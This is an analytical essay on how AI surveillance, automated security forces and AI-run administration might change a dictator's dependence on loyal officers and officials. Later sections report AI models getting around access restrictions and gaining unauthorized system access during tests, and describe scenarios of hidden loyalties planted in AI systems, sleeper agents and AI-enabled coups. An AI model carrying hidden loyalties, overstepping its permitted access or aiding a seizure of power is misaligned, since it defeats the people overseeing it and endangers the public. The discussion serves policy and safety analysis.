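Secret police have long opened letters and followed suspects, but they needed trusted people to do this work. A language model can read every message a few hundred officers send and pick out the handful a human should see. Other software can map who contacts whom, compare phone locations with duty rosters, and compare spending with salaries.

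Suppose two colonels command regiments near the palace and have no official business together. Their phones have been in the same suburb three times this month, and one colonel's wife has just moved her savings abroad. Each fact has innocent explanations, and in the past three different offices might have held these facts. Together they would give a security chief a reason to look more closely.

Ordinary chatbots can do parts of this surveillance work. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) tests seven kinds of request that correspond to components of existing surveillance systems, including mapping social ties. It also describes accounts that OpenAI banned for using ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool. The targets in that case were protesters, not officials.

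### Scoring officers in Turkey

There is little public evidence that any ruler uses AI to find disloyal generals or ministers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems for surveillance, policing and targeting, from the United States to China. None was meant for watching a ruler's inner circle. But the paper covers only systems with enough public documentation to study, so it would have missed a secret one.

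The closest documented case is the Turkish navy's FETÖ-Meter, an Excel program described in *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey’s post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021). It did not use machine learning. The government blamed the failed coup of July 2016 on followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, whom it calls FETÖ, and the navy used the program to look for those still in uniform. According to state media, a special unit collected data from 16 ministries and 25 other public bodies, including 19 million lines of banking data. It also processed phone and internet records for about a million numbers and profiled at least 810,000 people.

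| Item on the score card | Points |
|---|---|
| Using or downloading ByLock, a messaging app | 4 |
| Having a relative who did so | 0.5 to 2 |
| Holding an account at Bank Asya | 0.05 to 2 |
| Training as a general staff officer | 0.15 to 0.7 |
| High marks from superiors | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Divorce in 2015 or 2016 | 0.15 |

A score of 2 meant suspension or dismissal, and a score of 3 meant certain dismissal. Officers also collected points for good graduation marks, early promotion, postings abroad and work as an aide to a senior commander. If the points were simply added together, an officer with a brilliant career and nothing else against him could score 2.5. The pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah (2018) reported that the movement had helped its own people win promotion, which would explain these points, but the card still treated ability as evidence of disloyalty.

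Nobody outside the government can say how accurate the scores were. Daily Sabah credited the system with finding 4,500 suspects in the navy. Turkut and Yıldız attribute more than 20,000 military dismissals to it, while their publisher, Statewatch, puts the figure at more than 13,000 in its press release *Algorithmic persecution based on massive privacy violations*. Turkut and Yıldız rely heavily on interviews with ten dismissed officers now living abroad, all of whom deny any link to the movement. The system's designer, Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, said he had begun working on it seven or eight years before the coup attempt of July 2016, but whatever he had developed by then did not prevent the attempt.

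### Catching corrupt officials in China

China's Communist Party uses software to monitor its own officials, mainly to catch corruption. In early 2019, Chen reported in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* that one system had helped catch 8,721 officials in 30 counties and cities. The system could search more than 150 government databases, map officials' relationships and flag events such as a sudden rise in savings or a contract bid by a relative.

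Many officials resisted. Several local governments in Hunan province switched the system off, and a discipline official in Jiangxi told Chen that nobody wanted to hand over the data, although most complied under pressure. The developers had limited the trial to poor and remote areas partly to avoid provoking powerful officials, who are the people a ruler most needs to watch and the best placed to refuse.

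The party has since gone much further. *用AI查贪官* ("Using AI to catch corrupt officials"), a 2026 commentary by 马江博说趋势, cites official figures for a system in Zhejiang province. By August 2025 the system had produced 198,000 high-level alerts, and investigators had confirmed 73% of those they checked or closed. It still relies mostly on rules written by people, and human investigators decide what to do with each alert. In one case from the province, software matched two sets of records and found that a village official was drawing a public subsidy while claiming unemployment benefit.

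These results do not show that software can find plotters. Petty corruption is common and leaves evidence in the accounts, but two generals who agree on a coup during a walk may leave no record.

Some Chinese systems come closer to monitoring political behaviour. *科技赋能政治监督* (2026), an article in the discipline agency's newspaper, 中国纪检监察报, describes a city system that tracks the "political ecology" of party committees and issues graded warnings. In Gansu province, the party's personnel department is building digital profiles of all officials from deputy division chief upwards, according to 中国新闻周刊's *1200卷干部档案，有200多条问题* (2026). Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty* (2022) reported that a research institute in Hefei had announced a device that it said could test party members' loyalty from facial scans. The institute's post soon disappeared, and there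 is no good evidence that the device worked.

Similar reports have come from a democracy. In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's team was using AI to search staff messages for language hostile to Trump or Musk. Reuters could not confirm that this was happening. The agency denied using AI in personnel decisions but did not directly address surveillance.

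### A crowd and an inner circle

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that every warning system faces a trade-off between false alarms and misses. Someone has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the system flags him, and lowering that threshold catches more plotters but also flags more innocent people.

The trade-off is severe when real threats are rare. In one example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If "99% accurate" means it catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it catches about ten threats and flags about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one alarm in a thousand is real, so the police must either ignore most alarms or harass thousands of innocent people.

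Anastasopoulos and Lian do not apply this to a ruler's inner circle, where the numbers are very different. The second and third rows below use an example invented for this report, in which three of 300 senior officers are plotters.

| People scanned | Real threats | Accuracy | Threats flagged | Innocents flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99% | About 10 | About 10,000 | 0.1% |
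| 300 | 3 | 99% | About 3 | About 3 | 50% |
| 300 | 3 | 90% | About 3 | About 30 | 8% |

At 99% accuracy, the security chief has six suspects, three of them innocent, and can have all six followed. Suppose a second, independent check is right nine times in ten. It would clear all three innocents about 73% of the time, but it would clear at least one plotter about 27% of the time. The chief must still weigh accusing innocents against missing plotters, but with few enough suspects for a small staff to handle. A ruthless leader might skip the second check and arrest all six.

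The rare-event objection is therefore much weaker for elites than for whole populations. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves accept that AI is more useful when the state already has a suspect than when it must search through millions of strangers, and a ruler already has a file on every general.

But 99% is a generous assumption. A model needs examples to learn from, and even the longer of Timoneda and colleagues' two lists has only 176 failed coups. Most of those plotters never owned a mobile phone, so there is no phone data on them to train a model. A ruler could train the model on people he has purged, but it would learn to identify the people he suspected, who may not be the ones who were plotting. With only three plotters among 300 officers, he also has too few cases to measure the model's accuracy well.

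Loyalty can also change faster than any record of it. Pinochet joined the Chilean coup so late that an accurate report on his intentions a week earlier might have cleared him. A false alarm can turn a loyal commander into a plotter if he learns that he is under suspicion. Even correctly identifying a plotter does not make it safe to remove him, because that depends on how strong his friends are at the time.

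### How insiders can mislead the system

Once people know which signals the authorities look for, they stop sending them. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe citizens who use coded language, leave their phones at home or move to private chats. Officers can do the same, and many are trained in secrecy. Their ordinary work also gives them cover, since commanders have to meet each other, move troops and discuss who controls which roads.

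Avoiding surveillance makes plotting harder, however. Officers who dare not write or phone can approach fewer colleagues, and a general who leaves his phone behind may stand out if everyone else carries theirs. Monitoring might therefore prevent some coups without identifying any plotters, because officers believe they are being watched.

The same fear leaves the ruler with worse information. Reuters reported that a manager at the Environmental Protection Agency warned staff to be careful about what they said and typed. *AI赋能助力廉洁教育“精准滴灌* (2026), a commentary in China's official legal newspaper, 法治日报, recommends an app in which party members can anonymously confide their worries to an AI. An official who suspects that his superiors can read what he writes will confide only what is safe. A ruler can learn less from officials' apparent loyalty the more they perform it for the system.

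Subordinates distort the data as well. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials hide incidents when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. A general could similarly supply a false duty roster or report a rival's routine meetings as suspicious.

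AI can catch some of this by comparing sources. The developers of the Chinese anti-corruption system told Chen they could use satellite images to check whether a village had built a road it had received money for. An informer's account of a private conversation is harder to check, and it may be the only direct evidence of a plot.

### The person who runs the monitoring

A ruler who can't check an AI system's list of suspects depends on whoever produces the list. Cowhig (2026) observes in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption* that such systems always depend in practice on who controls the data and sets the criteria. A security chief with that control could hide his own plot and list his rivals as suspects for the ruler to purge.

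In Turkey, Yaycı personally chose the staff of the FETÖ-Meter unit. Turkut and Yıldız report that he picked people close to him and officers whom prosecutors had pursued in earlier coup-plot trials, which the government later blamed on Gülen's followers. Those officers had a motive for revenge. One interviewee, who worked in the unit for three months, said he added names from older blacklists, including those of dead officers. Turkish Minute, an outlet run by exiles, quotes a former officer who says that someone removed a colonel from the list after the program flagged him, and that ultranationalists escaped the usual consequences. These claims come from opponents of the purge, but the system's design would have made such tampering easy.

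A presidential decree demoted Yaycı in May 2020, and he resigned three days later. Al-Monitor (2020) reported speculation that President Erdoğan was distancing himself from anti-Western groups in the military. It is unclear whether Yaycı's profiling work played a part, but the episode shows that a president with firm control over appointments can still remove the person who built his monitoring system.

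Stalin dealt with the same danger by having two successive police chiefs shot. AI could reduce the number of people involved in surveillance, which would leave fewer potential traitors but also fewer witnesses if the chief changed the results. A ruler could give two separate teams the same data and compare their lists of suspects. That would expose crude tampering by one team but not false data given to both, and he would still need trusted technicians to run the comparison.

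### Iran in January 2026

Iran had spent more than a decade building one of the world's most extensive known surveillance systems when protests began in Tehran's markets on 28 December 2025. *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* reports that they spread to about 200 towns and cities in all 31 provinces and peaked on 8 January. Some protesters received texts warning that the authorities had noted their presence. Others covered their faces, and Forbidden Stories describes a video of a man smashing a street camera while a crowd cheered.

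The government resorted to force. It cut the internet and phone lines on 8 January, and Amnesty International reports that security forces killed thousands of people that day and the next. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that more than 30,000 people may have died. The regime survived because enough armed men were willing to shoot, and automated forces might one day make rulers less dependent on such men.

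Surveillance was more useful after the protests. The Irish Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026) describes how the authorities used facial recognition and phone data to find people who had taken part, then detained them and interrogated them for hours. The authorities also suspended the SIM cards of some people who had posted about the protests. Some Iranians said the software had wrongly identified them.

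These were citizens, so the crackdown is weak evidence of whether Iran's rulers could spot a disloyal general. The following month's events are more relevant to small groups. On 28 February a joint US-Israeli air strike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. An Israeli official told ABC15 that Israel had hacked Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier. Berman's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* summarizes a *Financial Times* report that Israel had used algorithms to work out the daily routines of top bodyguards, and that the CIA had human intelligence on Khamenei himself.

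The cameras had not enabled the government to head off a mass uprising, but they were good enough for an enemy to follow a few known men. They could show where a bodyguard went each day, but not whether he was loyal. A plotter inside the regime with access to the cameras could also have used them to follow the leader's guards.

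## Would automated security forces end the need for loyal soldiers?

Iran's rulers stayed in power in January 2026 because enough armed men obeyed orders to shoot. Hosni Mubarak lost power in Egypt in 2011 after his army stood aside. A ruler with automated security forces might not have to wonder whether they would obey, and several writers on AI argue that he would not need loyal soldiers at all.

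*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways human security forces restrain a government. Soldiers and police can overthrow it, or let others do so, so a ruler cannot treat them or the communities they come from too badly. They can also refuse particular orders, collectively or individually. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automation weakens both checks.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, argues that AI could free a ruler from having to win and keep soldiers' allegiance. Developers could build an AI force with singular loyalty, meaning that it obeys one person and no office, law or group. The ruler could then replace even the allies who had helped him take power.

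The three researchers do not expect military AI to have this property by default. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a foreign threat buys robots in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. The head of state is usually also commander-in-chief, so his demand for obedience sounds legitimate. A dictator would probably meet less resistance, because few people around him could insist on legal limits.

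An automated security force would not have to replace the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening, so a fairly small automated guard might also be enough to defeat a coup. Unlike the rival forces De Bruin studied, it would not need a motive to fight the plotters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the argument to popular revolts, which a dictator could suppress with drones and robots.

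These arguments are about future systems. Forethought assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems would not build power bases of their own "if successfully controlled", which is a demanding condition.

### How much had armies and police automated by late 2026?

No country had an army or police force that could work without people. Automation had gone furthest in drones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes Russia's Lancet, an attack drone that tracks targets with an Nvidia computer module. It also cites a 2021 report by UN investigators that autonomous drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, although the investigators did not make clear whether the drones had attacked without an operator's command.

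Armies want drones that can finish an attack on their own partly because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. People still decide whether to launch these drones and where to send them.

Drones can also need large crews. In 2011 the US Air Force said that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, including mechanics and the analysts who watched its video. Small drones need far fewer. In 2025 a Ukrainian unit told the Wall Street Journal that AI software for coordinating its drones had cut the crew for a typical mission from nine people to three. Those figures exclude the people who build, repair and deliver the drones.

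Police forces have automated less of their physical work. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a robot that an officer was steering. Some American police departments send camera drones to emergency calls before officers arrive. Officers still search homes, make arrests and guard prisoners, and a ruler who wants to purge a general needs all of that done.

### What would happen to the costs of human forces?

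Full automation would affect each of the five costs of relying on human forces differently.

Automated forces would help a ruler most by reducing the risk that soldiers refuse to defend him. In Paine's model, competent officers may let a ruler fall because they expect to keep their posts after he is gone. Robots have no careers to protect, so if they worked as intended, a ruler could have a force that was both strong and certain to fight for him.

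Pay would also fall. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. The ruler also would not have to give robots pensions, housing or a share of the oil business. But some of the savings would go to the technicians who maintain them, who are harder to replace than ordinary guards. A ruler who replaced 10,000 guards with robots and 100 technicians could pay each technician 50 times a guard's wage and still cut his wage bill in half.

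Robots could train together every day without giving any colonel a following, so the military weakness that coup-proofing causes would largely disappear from the force itself. It would return when the ruler chose engineers, because an engineer skilled enough to find a hidden fault in the software could also plant one.

Automated forces could improve a ruler's information in some ways and worsen it in others. Sensor data sent to him straight from the machines could make it harder for generals to exaggerate a threat. But whoever selects the data for him could still mislead him, as a dishonest security chief could with a list of suspects. Police robots might also gather less information than human officers, since people tell a local policeman things they would not tell a machine.

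Automated security forces could lower or raise the risk of civil war. Without human troops, no garrison commander could lead a regiment into rebellion. However, a ruler who needed no soldiers could exclude every group but his own from power, and excluded groups are more likely to rebel. The dismissed soldiers would also know how to fight. After the American occupation authorities disbanded Iraq's army in 2003, some of its officers joined the insurgency.

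### The people behind the machines

Somebody has to repair, supply, program and command an automated force. As long as people do this work, they can stop the force, some much faster than others.

| Work | How the people doing it could stop the force | When the ruler would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Leave machines unrepaired or unarmed | Within days or weeks |
| Supply | Hold back batteries, ammunition or spare parts | Within days or months |
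| Software updates | Withhold a repair, or add instructions of their own | At once, or only in a crisis |
| Command access | Lock the ruler out, or give orders in his place | Within minutes |

If mechanics go on strike, a ruler has time to replace them or threaten their families, but not if the person who controls the command network locks him out during a coup. The people most dangerous to him would therefore probably be a few engineers and officers with access to the software and the codes, in a position like that of a presidential guard. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) likewise argues that an AI-enabled coup would not need many conspirators, and could come from people with privileged access to the system or people who gained access without permission.

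Engineers would have the same reason as Paine's competent officers to stay out of a fight. A new government would want its robots to work, so it would probably keep the people who understood them. But engineers have no troops of their own, and a ruler could house them in a guarded compound and watch them closely.

Having fewer guardians does not necessarily make a ruler safer. As in the volunteer's dilemma, someone is more likely to act against the ruler when fewer people could, because each finds it harder to assume that another will. But two engineers are also much easier to watch, pay and threaten than ten, and that might matter more for a dictator.

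Outside suppliers can constrain a ruler in a similar way. In 2022, by his own account, Elon Musk declined a request to activate his company's Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. In February 2026, the American AI company Anthropic refused a US Defense Department demand to drop its limits on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that it said kept similar limits.

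A supplier's refusal is most effective when the force needs a continuing service and nobody else can provide it. A company can switch off a satellite link, but it can't easily take back a chip it has already sold. Nvidia's modules have turned up in Lancet drones even though American export controls restrict their sale to Russia. A ruler who had bought his robots outright and stockpiled parts could ignore the supplier for a while, but he would gradually fall behind on repairs and security updates.

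Each person a ruler still needed would therefore matter more than an ordinary soldier does now. Forethought expects that AI could eventually do the engineering, manufacturing and repairs as well. If it did, the engineers and mechanics would no longer be a check on the ruler, and his safety would depend on whether the machines obeyed him.

### A force that obeys somebody else

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it seems to serve its owner but would follow someone else's orders when it mattered. Forethought describes how a hidden loyalty might reach an army. In its scenario, the head of an AI company replaces its engineers with AI systems that obey only him. He orders them to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of systems, which does the same to the generation after that. The company's AI then helps design military robots. The robots pass the army's tests and go into service,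 and he later orders them to seize the capital.

Researchers have trained experimental models, known as sleeper agents, to hide a behaviour until a particular signal appears. But Forethought judged in April 2025 that this kind of deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that planting a hidden loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult. It expects planting one to become easier when AI systems do most of the development work and few people are left to inspect it.

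Dictators might be especially exposed to hidden loyalties in their automated forces. Few control a leading AI company, so most would have to buy their systems from abroad or from one favoured firm at home. Their inspectors would probably have weaker AI than the builder, which would make a hidden loyalty harder to find. The loyalty could also be present in every copy of the software from the start, so the secret police would have no conversations between plotters to overhear.

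Breaking into the system could have the same result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack could disable an automated army or give the attacker control of it. Forethought adds that if one company's AI designed most of the weapons, they might share flaws, so an attacker could take over many of them at once.

The British government's AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The developers' safeguards were off, and according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching and a setup error gave the models a head start. The test also did not involve military systems, which may have no connection to the internet. Still, an older OpenAI model had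 failed every attempt on the same network, and this speed of change should worry a ruler, because a robot guard that was secure when he bought it might not be secure a year later.

A ruler could protect himself by buying from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier independently has a 10% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty to itself. With one supplier, he has a 10% chance of losing the whole force. If he divides the force equally among three, the chance that at least one part is disloyal rises to 27%, but the chance that most of the force is disloyal falls to about 3%.

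The calculation assumes the suppliers are independent. Forethought warns that separate manufacturers may all rely on AI from the same developer. In that case, a single hidden loyalty could affect all three parts, and the ruler would be back to 10%. Dividing the force also makes it harder to coordinate, one of the problems automation was supposed to remove.

Forethought also proposes remote off-switches that do not depend on the AI's own judgement, and command systems that require several people to approve major orders. It recommends these safeguards to stop leaders from misusing the force. A ruler might also want them in case someone stole his codes or the robots malfunctioned. But the person with the off-switch could disable his guard during a coup, and an officer whose approval he needed could refuse it, much as Pinochet's fellow commanders refused to sign his decree in 1988. If he kept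 every code and switch himself, plotters would only need to capture him.

### Would the machines do what the ruler wanted?

Rulers control generals largely through rewards and fear, and neither works on software. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI cannot be motivated or deterred by sanctions, and that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to losing control of it as democracies. He is writing about government in general, and his claim that such systems escape state control altogether seems too strong, since their owners can retrain them or shut them down. But a dictator would need technicians to do that, whereas he can threaten a disobedient general himself.

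Today's AI systems do not always stay within the limits people set for them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases with minimal real-world impact in which its Claude models got around access restrictions and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

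Neither case shows how an automated army would behave. Both involve general-purpose models that work on computers, not weapons built for a narrow task. Getting around a website's restrictions to finish a job is also very different from joining a plot against the person who assigned it. OpenAI could hold back a flawed model and release a better one later, while a ruler who expected a coup next week might use his robots despite their flaws.

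For a ruler, the more serious problem may be that identical machines can make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose he orders 1,000 soldiers to defend the palace, and each has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others. About 800 will obey, almost certainly between 760 and 840. Now suppose he has 1,000 robots running the same software, which has a 20% chance of misjudging the situation. If every robot makes the same judgement, there is an 80% chance that all of them defend him and a 20% chance that none do. The average is the same, but the second force is much less reliable. Real soldiers also watch each other and may change sides together, so the contrast would usually be less sharp.

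Misjudgement is a danger in a coup because the two sides may wear the same uniform and claim to act for the same government. Plotters can exploit this confusion. After Turkey's failed 2016 coup, many conscripts said their officers had told them they were on an exercise. AI systems can act on similar misinformation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. A plotter with access to a robot guard might not need to change its loyalty if he could convince it that an attack on the palace was a drill.

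A cautious ruler could keep human officers in charge of the robots to catch such mistakes, but those officers could then refuse his orders or join a plot. Unreliable AI would therefore give his colleagues some protection as long as he knew it was unreliable and had time to be careful.

A ruler could also test the machines far more thoroughly than he could test any general. Engineers could run the software through thousands of simulated coups, with false orders, jammed radios and mutineers in familiar uniforms, and correct the errors they found. This might make accidental failures rare. Testing would be less useful for finding a hidden loyalty, because software secretly designed to obey someone else might pass every test, and a ruler who could not read the code would have to trust the engineers who ran the tests.

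## Would AI-run administration end the need for a party and officials?

A ruler with a reliable robot guard would still have to collect taxes, pay pensions and find out what was happening in distant provinces. Officials do this work, and they can do it slowly or badly when they dislike their orders. In many dictatorships a ruling party works alongside them. Its members pass on orders, report local discontent, share out jobs and contracts among supporters, and pick out promising recruits. The party also gives ambitious people a career that would end if the regime fell.

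Officials and party members can use their positions to restrain a leader, so he might like to replace them with software. AI agents can already do much of the office work. Replacing the party would be harder, because a leader needs some of its members on his side whether or not they do useful work.

### Why dictators pass over able people

A ruler who could be sure of everyone's loyalty would appoint the most capable people he could find. Many rulers choose less capable ones because of the loyalty-competence trade-off, which Egorov and Sonin modelled in a 2011 paper. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin calls that version a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how dictatorships work but no precise forecasts.

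Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, present a newer version. A ruler is in real danger in some years but can't tell which. He can take costly precautions, which always save him, or carry on as usual, which is fatal if the danger is real. His adviser sees signs of danger, and the adviser's competence is the probability that he reads them correctly. An adviser who sees a warning can report it and keep his wage. Or he can assure the ruler that all is well and hope that the opposition wins and rewards him. If the ruler survives, he discovers the lie and the adviser gets nothing. In simplified form, the adviser lies if

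(chance that the danger is real, given the warning) × (reward from the opposition) > wage

Suppose the danger is real one year in five, the wage is 5 and the reward is 8. An adviser who reads the signs correctly 90% of the time can be 69% sure that a warning is real. Lying is then worth 5.5 to him, more than his wage, so he lies. If he is right only 80% of the time, he can be only 50% sure, and lying is worth 4, so he tells the truth. Now suppose that one adviser in three could expect the reward, and the ruler does not know which.

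| Adviser | Ruler's chance of falling | Chance of any wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, possibly disloyal | 8% | 13% |
| Right 80% of the time | 4% | 20% |
| Right 90% of the time, certainly loyal | 2% | 10% |

The ruler makes more mistakes with the less able adviser, but fewer fatal ones. He does better with the less able adviser if losing power would be ten times as bad for him as taking the precautions, but with the able one if it would be only three times as bad. Egorov and Sonin argue that repression makes losing power worse, because a ruler who has jailed or killed his opponents can expect the same treatment if he falls. He therefore values loyalty more as his rule goes on. They note that Putin has given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards.

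Zakharov (2016) argues in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* that an able minister has less reason to take risks for the current ruler. Much like the competent officers in Paine's model, he can hope that the next ruler will need him too.

Egorov and Sonin list five empirical studies that support the trade-off. In one of them, the political scientist Daniel Mattingly (2024) examined appointments in China's armed forces. As the theory predicts, he found that leaders favoured officers with personal ties to them when the main threats were domestic, and more capable officers when the threats came from abroad. But personal ties are an imperfect measure of loyalty, since a leader may also be the best judge of his old colleagues' ability.

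### What governments use AI for

Most of the published figures come from democracies. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed AI use in 2023 and 2024 among its members, except the United States and Germany. Its *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 31 of 36 countries used AI for internal processes and 27 for public services, but only 13 for policymaking. Where governments used generative AI, it mostly helped staff draft, search and summarize.

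These figures predate the spread of AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps by themselves. On 20 October 2026, Japan's Digital Agency began giving government staff tools to build their own agents, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」*. The tools are part of a system that about 180,000 officials use.

Agents have also begun to handle cases. In Futian, a district of Shenzhen in southern China, they check seven types of document when someone applies to change a health permit. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reports that this used to take staff up to a working day, and that the system now gives them an opinion within minutes. Xinhua's Korean-language service reports that an agent made by Baidu answers residents' complaints in a district of Wuhan, sorts them and sends out work orders.

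Monitoring matters more to a ruler who suspects that officials are ignoring him. Brazil's Alice system examined nearly 191,000 public purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits. An assistant in Futian tracks tasks across departments, and Human Resources Online reports that it can raise the share finished on time by 25%. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) also suggest using AI to judge whether policies have met their goals. A leader with such tools could check for himself whether a province had carried out his order, rather than asking its governor.

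None of these governments describes an AI system that appoints, promotes or dismisses officials by itself. The Chinese guidelines encourage experiments with agents but limit AI models to a "supportive" role. A Futian official said in 2025 that the district's digital employees could not make decisions independently, and that each had a human supervisor who took full responsibility for it.

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, announced the boldest plan. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* sets a target of moving half of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". It does not specify which decisions the agents would make. The government promises to retrain federal employees, and ministers' performance reviews will depend on how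 well and how quickly they adopt the technology, which suggests that the rulers still expect to need ministers.

Human approval may mean little in practice. Sania and colleagues compared surveillance and policing systems and found that users often followed the rules for human oversight so poorly that the rules had no effect. An official who has to approve hundreds of AI recommendations a day could similarly end up signing them without checking. The software would then make many of the decisions, though a person would still be legally responsible for them.

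### Able software and loyal ministers

If AI supplied the competence, a ruler could choose ministers for loyalty alone. This is an inference from the theory, and no government is known to have tried it. In the example above, an AI system that was right 90% of the time and reported honestly to the ruler would put him in the bottom row of the table. He could give the finance ministry to a cousin who knew nothing about finance, and let AI agents prepare the budget, draft the orders and check that officials had carried them out.

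The ruler could also leave some posts empty. Sékou Touré did this in Guinea, but somebody still had to do the missing ministers' work. Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja are developing a model in which a deputy can try to seize the ruler's position, which gives the ruler a reason not to appoint one. AI that did a deputy's work would make it easier to leave that post empty, and insiders who wanted to remove the ruler would have one fewer obvious replacement.

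von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, makes a broader version of this argument. He suggests that advanced AI could help autocrats process information and make decisions, which has been one of their main weaknesses compared with democracies. Better processing would help most where the problem is volume, such as thousands of reports that nobody has time to read. It would help less where local officials have falsified the reports, as they do when honest ones bring punishment.

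Egorov and Sonin's reasoning also suggests how the plan could go wrong. They point out that a ruler in effect shares power with a subordinate when he relies on information only that subordinate has. The engineer who maintains the ruler's AI adviser could alter a warning before the ruler saw it, and a cabinet of loyal but mediocre ministers would struggle to notice. Unless the ruler could check the system himself, he would again depend on an able and possibly disloyal adviser, in this case the engineer (the top row of the table).

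The other danger comes from the ministers. In the model, a less able adviser tells the truth because he can't judge when the ruler is weak enough to betray. If he can ask an AI system, his judgement may improve from 80% to 90% accuracy, and lying becomes worthwhile. A ruler might therefore want AI that improved his ministers' budgets without improving their political judgement. He could try to keep the best political analysis for himself, but a minister might get much of it anyway from a foreign chatbot on his phone.

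### What a party adds

Much of a party's work is also office work. The Chinese guidelines recommend using AI to match people and companies with the benefits they qualify for. A regime that wanted to reward loyal districts could use similar software. The table below is a rough judgement of how much of this work agents could do in late 2026.

| What a party does | What AI agents could do | What they would leave undone |
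|---|---|---|
| Passes on orders | Draft, send and track them | Persuading or threatening a reluctant mayor |
| Gathers information | Sort complaints and summarize reports | Hearing what people tell only a neighbour they trust |
| Distributes rewards | Find recipients and process payments | Making recipients feel they owe a local patron a favour |
| Recruits | Screen applications and keep files | Testing loyalty over years of shared work and risk |
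| Gives supporters a stake | Very little | Offering careers they would lose if the regime fell |

The last task is the hardest to automate, because the jobs themselves are the reward for loyalty. A party secretary's salary and hope of promotion give him a reason to oppose a coup. He loses both if a machine replaces him, which may look easy to do if he spends his days on paperwork. If he is popular in his district, a rival of the leader would want his support.

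The risk depends on where his influence comes from. In Boix and Svolik's example, the ruler has 30% of the country's power and relies on allies for the other 30% he needs to govern. A challenger with the outsiders' 40% must win over two-thirds of those allies. Suppose AI takes over the work of half the allies and the ruler dismisses them.

If those allies had their own followers, such as a clan or a trade union, they take their 15% with them. Outsiders then hold 55%, and a challenger needs the support of only a third of the remaining allies. But if the allies' power came entirely from their posts, the ruler keeps it. His share rises to 45%, and the 55% held by everyone else is not enough to replace him. So a ruler could automate a ministry of clerks fairly safely, but replacing a powerful regional boss might weaken him, even if the software did the job well.

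A cautious ruler could keep paying supporters after AI had taken over their work. They would still have an income to protect, but he could stop the payments at any time without disrupting the government. Supporters who understood this would have reason to resist automation while he still needed their work.

### The people who supply the AI

Somebody has to build and run the software, as with robot guards. Futian's district government commissioned a company to develop its AI agents, and the OECD found that many governments rely on commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT. Some governments prefer open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers, partly to avoid depending on one supplier. This protects them if a company cuts off its service, but they still need their own technicians.

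China's guidelines concentrate control of these systems. County governments should, in principle, use the models and computing resources of the level above them instead of building their own. Provinces are to run shared platforms and keep a single register of models, data and computing power. The stated aims of avoiding waste and security risks are sensible. But whoever manages a shared system could see much of what lower offices were doing, and perhaps influence it. Stalin's colleagues made the mistake of seeing the general secretary's job as merely administrative. A ruler who saw the head of his AI platform the same way could create a powerful rival.

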